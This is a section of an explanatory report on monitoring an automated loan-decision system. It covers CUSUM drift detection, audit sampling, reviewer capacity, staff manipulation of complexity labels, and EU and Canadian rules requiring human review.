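### Detecting the change

To detect drift, the office keeps a running total called a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each audit, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the bad error rate than at the good one. For a rise from 5% to 20%:

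- An error adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39.
- A correct decision subtracts ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17.
- If the total would fall below zero, it stays at zero.

The floor prevents a long good record from delaying the alarm. Without it, 1,000 audits at the normal error rate would leave the total about 94 below zero, and the office would need hundreds of audits after the change to bring it back to zero.

The alarm sounds when the total passes 4. Three errors in a row trigger it, since they add 4.16. After the change, each audit raises the total by 0.14 on average, which suggests a delay of 4/0.14, or about 29 audits. A fuller calculation that includes the floor gives about 26, roughly half a day's audits.

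False alarms are the price of this speed. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe the choice of limit as a balance between false alarms and delay. These are the averages for two limits, with the error rate constant at 5% in the second column and at 20% in the third:

| Limit | Audits between false alarms | Audits to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 1,000 | About 26 |
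| 6 | About 7,000 | About 40 |

At 50 audits a day, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about every 20 working days, which would be too often to send every application to a person each time. The office therefore looks for a cause at 4, such as a software update or a change in the applicants, and switches to the drift thresholds at 6. Waiting for the higher limit takes 14 more audits, about a quarter of a day, and reduces false switches to about one in 140 working days.

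An office with different error rates must calculate its own figures. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, use the same kind of weights to monitor hospitals. To set the limit, they simulate 100,000 sequences of results with no change in quality, record the highest total in each, and choose a limit that only a small share of the sequences exceed.

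The normal error rate must be measured with the same kind of audits that feed the detector. If auditors were wrong 2% of the time and nobody settled disagreements, a 5% error rate would be measured as 6.8%. With a limit of 4, the detector would then raise a false alarm about every 380 audits instead of every 1,000.

The detector reacts slowly to small changes. At any error rate below about 11%, correct decisions lower the total faster than errors raise it. That suits this office fairly well, because reviewing simple applications is worthwhile only when the system's error rate exceeds 12%. An office that needed to detect a rise from 5% to 8% would have to choose different weights and accept a much longer delay.

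Fifty audits a day cost 500. Cutting them to ten would save 400 a day but lengthen the average delay before the switch from less than a day to four days. A day at a 20% error rate costs the office 15,000 more than a day at 5%. If the office could repair the system soon after the switch, the larger audit would save more than it costs if drift occurred more than about once in 120 working days.

### Allowing for the mix of applications

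The error rate can also rise because the office receives harder applications, even though the system is no worse at any of them. Hubig and colleagues handle this problem in hospitals by adjusting the weights to each patient's risk. The office could adjust them using the system's confidence score.

Suppose p is the stated chance of error on an application, and drift multiplies the odds of error by R. An error adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) to the running total, and a correct decision subtracts ln(1 − p + Rp). If the chance of error rises from 5% to 20%, the odds are multiplied by 4.75, so R = 4.75. An error then adds 1.52 if the decision had 99% confidence but only 0.80 if it had 70%, because errors are less surprising at lower confidence. The total therefore rises only when errors exceed what the scores predict.

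*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) develops a similar chart and notes that it needs only the predictions and the outcomes. An office could therefore use one even if the supplier keeps the details of its model secret.

A system that retrains itself is harder to monitor. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), a cautious monitor of this kind detected fewer than 1% of changes, because the classifier adapted before enough errors had accumulated. Quick recovery is useful, but the retrained system may score the same applications differently, which would make the office's thresholds wrong. The office should therefore require the supplier to keep each version fixed, and should restart its own estimates when a new version arrives.

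### Small groups

A random sample of 50 applications contains only two or three complex ones. If the system got worse only at complex applications, a separate detector for them would take about 10 working days to raise an alarm and 16 to switch regimes. A single detector for all applications would probably miss the change, because the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 5.75%.

The office can shorten the delay by auditing ten complex applications and 40 simple ones each day. The alarm for complex applications then comes after two or three days, and the one for simple applications still comes within a day. To estimate the overall error rate, the office weights each group's audited error rate by its share of all applications, 5% for complex and 95% for simple.

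Sampling can't solve the problem for very rare cases. If four applicants a day earn income in a foreign currency, 26 audits take more than six days if the office audits every one, and more than five weeks if it audits one a day. Hubig and colleagues found the same difficulty in small hospitals, which treated about seven patients a year for a given condition. In most of their simulations, a real decline at such a hospital triggered no alarm within the year.

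Small samples also make it hard to set the threshold. If 20 audits of a group find no errors, its error rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of audits). *Who Is the Regression About?* uses this upper limit instead of zero to choose where to audit next. Otherwise, the groups auditors knew least about would get the fewest audits.

One remedy is to *pool* evidence across groups. Suppose the office audits 20 foreign-currency applications and finds three errors, or 15%. With h at 4%, the gap of 11 percentage points would be barely enough to justify reviewing them all. But three errors could be bad luck. The office might count the 5% rate for complex applications in general as 40 extra audits with two errors. The estimate would then be five errors in 60, or 8.3%, which is too low to justify review.

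The choice of 40 therefore decides the outcome. It reflects how similar the office believes the groups to be, and the office can base it on how much their error rates have differed in the past. If the office can't justify a figure, it can audit more before changing the threshold. The procedure in *Who Is the Regression About?* also waits for enough data. It returned no verdict on a sample of 400 records that contained only four missed cases, but returned one on a sample of 1,500.

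### Leaving the drift regime

Under the drift thresholds, the system still records the decision it would have made on each application, so auditors can check whether its accuracy has recovered. The office keeps a second running total with the signs reversed. Each correct decision adds 0.17 and each error subtracts 1.39. The office can return to the normal thresholds when this total passes 6.

Once the error rate has really fallen back to 5%, passing the test to return to normal takes about 58 audits on average, compared with 40 to enter the drift regime at the same limit, because a correct decision is weaker evidence than an error, as in factory inspection. A system that was still wrong 20% of the time would pass by luck less than once every 4,000 audits on average. As in MIL-STD-1916, the office also has to identify and correct the cause before it returns to normal.

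### When reviewers run out

After the switch, all 1,000 applications a day should go to a person, but reviewers have time for only 100. The office must decide in advance what happens to the rest. In this design, the system may not decide alone in any group where the estimated error rate of unreviewed decisions is above 10%, so the other 900 applications wait.

Waiting is a short-term measure because two days create a backlog of 1,800 applications, which would take reviewers 18 days to clear. The office uses the two days to learn what has changed. It picks its 100 daily reviews at random and has reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. Together, these reviews and the audits provide 300 randomly chosen cases in two days, enough to estimate the new error rate to within about five percentage points and make a first correction to the scores.

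Corrected scores show which applications most need a reviewer, but reviewing those may still leave too many errors. Suppose reviewers check the 100 lowest-scoring applications each day, which contain 70 of the day's 200 errors. The system would still get 130 of the other 900 wrong, or 14%, which is above the limit. No threshold can then fix the error rate, as with Wang and Rachev's capacity limit. The office has to restore an earlier version of the system, have the supplier retrain it, hire reviewers or accept fewer applications.

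Under this design, managers cannot divert the 60 readings reserved for audits and reviewer checks to the backlog, because without the audits nobody would know when to return to normal.

### Manipulation and unequal errors

Once complexity determines how the office treats an application, people have reasons to influence the measure. A broker might leave out a client's second company to avoid the request for audited accounts, and an employee with a daily target might label a slow file "simple". EDPS describes a similar pressure on staff in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but managers rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review.

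The error rate alone wouldn't reveal this. If a quarter of complex applications went through as simple ones without accounts, the error rate for "simple" applications would rise only from 5% to about 5.3%. Auditors should therefore reclassify each application from its documents. The office should also investigate if the share of applications classified as complex falls suddenly, and it shouldn't let people with volume targets classify applications.

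An average can also hide unequal treatment. An overall error rate of 5% could mean 15% for one-tenth of applicants and 3.9% for everyone else. Reviewing that tenth would be worthwhile, but it would make those applicants wait longer than others for a decision. Correcting the system for them would be better. To discover the problem, the office needs audits that record the relevant characteristic, where the law allows it.

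*KAISEN* (2026) uses a cumulative sum to monitor differences in error rates between groups of patients. In 48 simulated runs with three alarm limits, stricter limits missed some changes. The average delay excluded those runs, which made detection look faster than it was. *KAISEN* recommends no standard limit. An organisation has to weigh the harm of delay against the work that false alarms create.

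Human review may not make decisions fairer, either. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and the other was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

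### Cases that a person must handle whatever the score

Some laws provide for human involvement in a decision regardless of the system's confidence score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" (as summarised in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the affected person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

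A newer rule, Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, covers consumer loans directly. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can request human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment. An applicant the system rejected with 99% confidence has the same right as one it was unsure about. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

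Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't yet apply to lenders. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include credit assessment systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system. It doesn't generally require them to review every decision, so a threshold rule could be compatible with it.

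Canada's rules, which apply to its federal government but not to private lenders, are stricter for important decisions. Green reports that agencies using high-risk systems must have a person make the final decision. A threshold could then determine how closely an official examines a case, but not whether one does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* also requires agencies to update their impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes.

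In the loan office, legally required reviews must come first and use the same review capacity. If the system rejects 200 applicants a day and 15% of them ask for a human review, those requests take up 30 of the 100 daily reviews. Adding the 60 low-scoring applications brings the office close to its limit even in normal conditions. Drift would probably bring more requests, since the system would wrongly reject more people.

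A legal right to human review doesn't ensure that the review corrects errors. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do what the policies expect. He warns that such policies can create a false sense of security and shift blame to junior staff. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

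Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They argue that oversight works only if the person has the power to change the outcome, enough information, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce risk. A reviewer with three minutes per file and a manager who discourages overrides would probably lack at least the necessary power and information.

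The explanations that the credit directive requires may help applicants more than reviewers. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with advice from a machine-learning system. When the advice was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The office could have its reviewers reach their own decision on a contested application before reading the system's explanation.

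The checks on reviewers should also include reviews that applicants request, so that the office learns whether those reviews change wrong decisions. But these reviews shouldn't count towards the system's error rate. Most of the applicants who request one will be those the system rejected, so their cases, like the applications with low scores, aren't a random sample.
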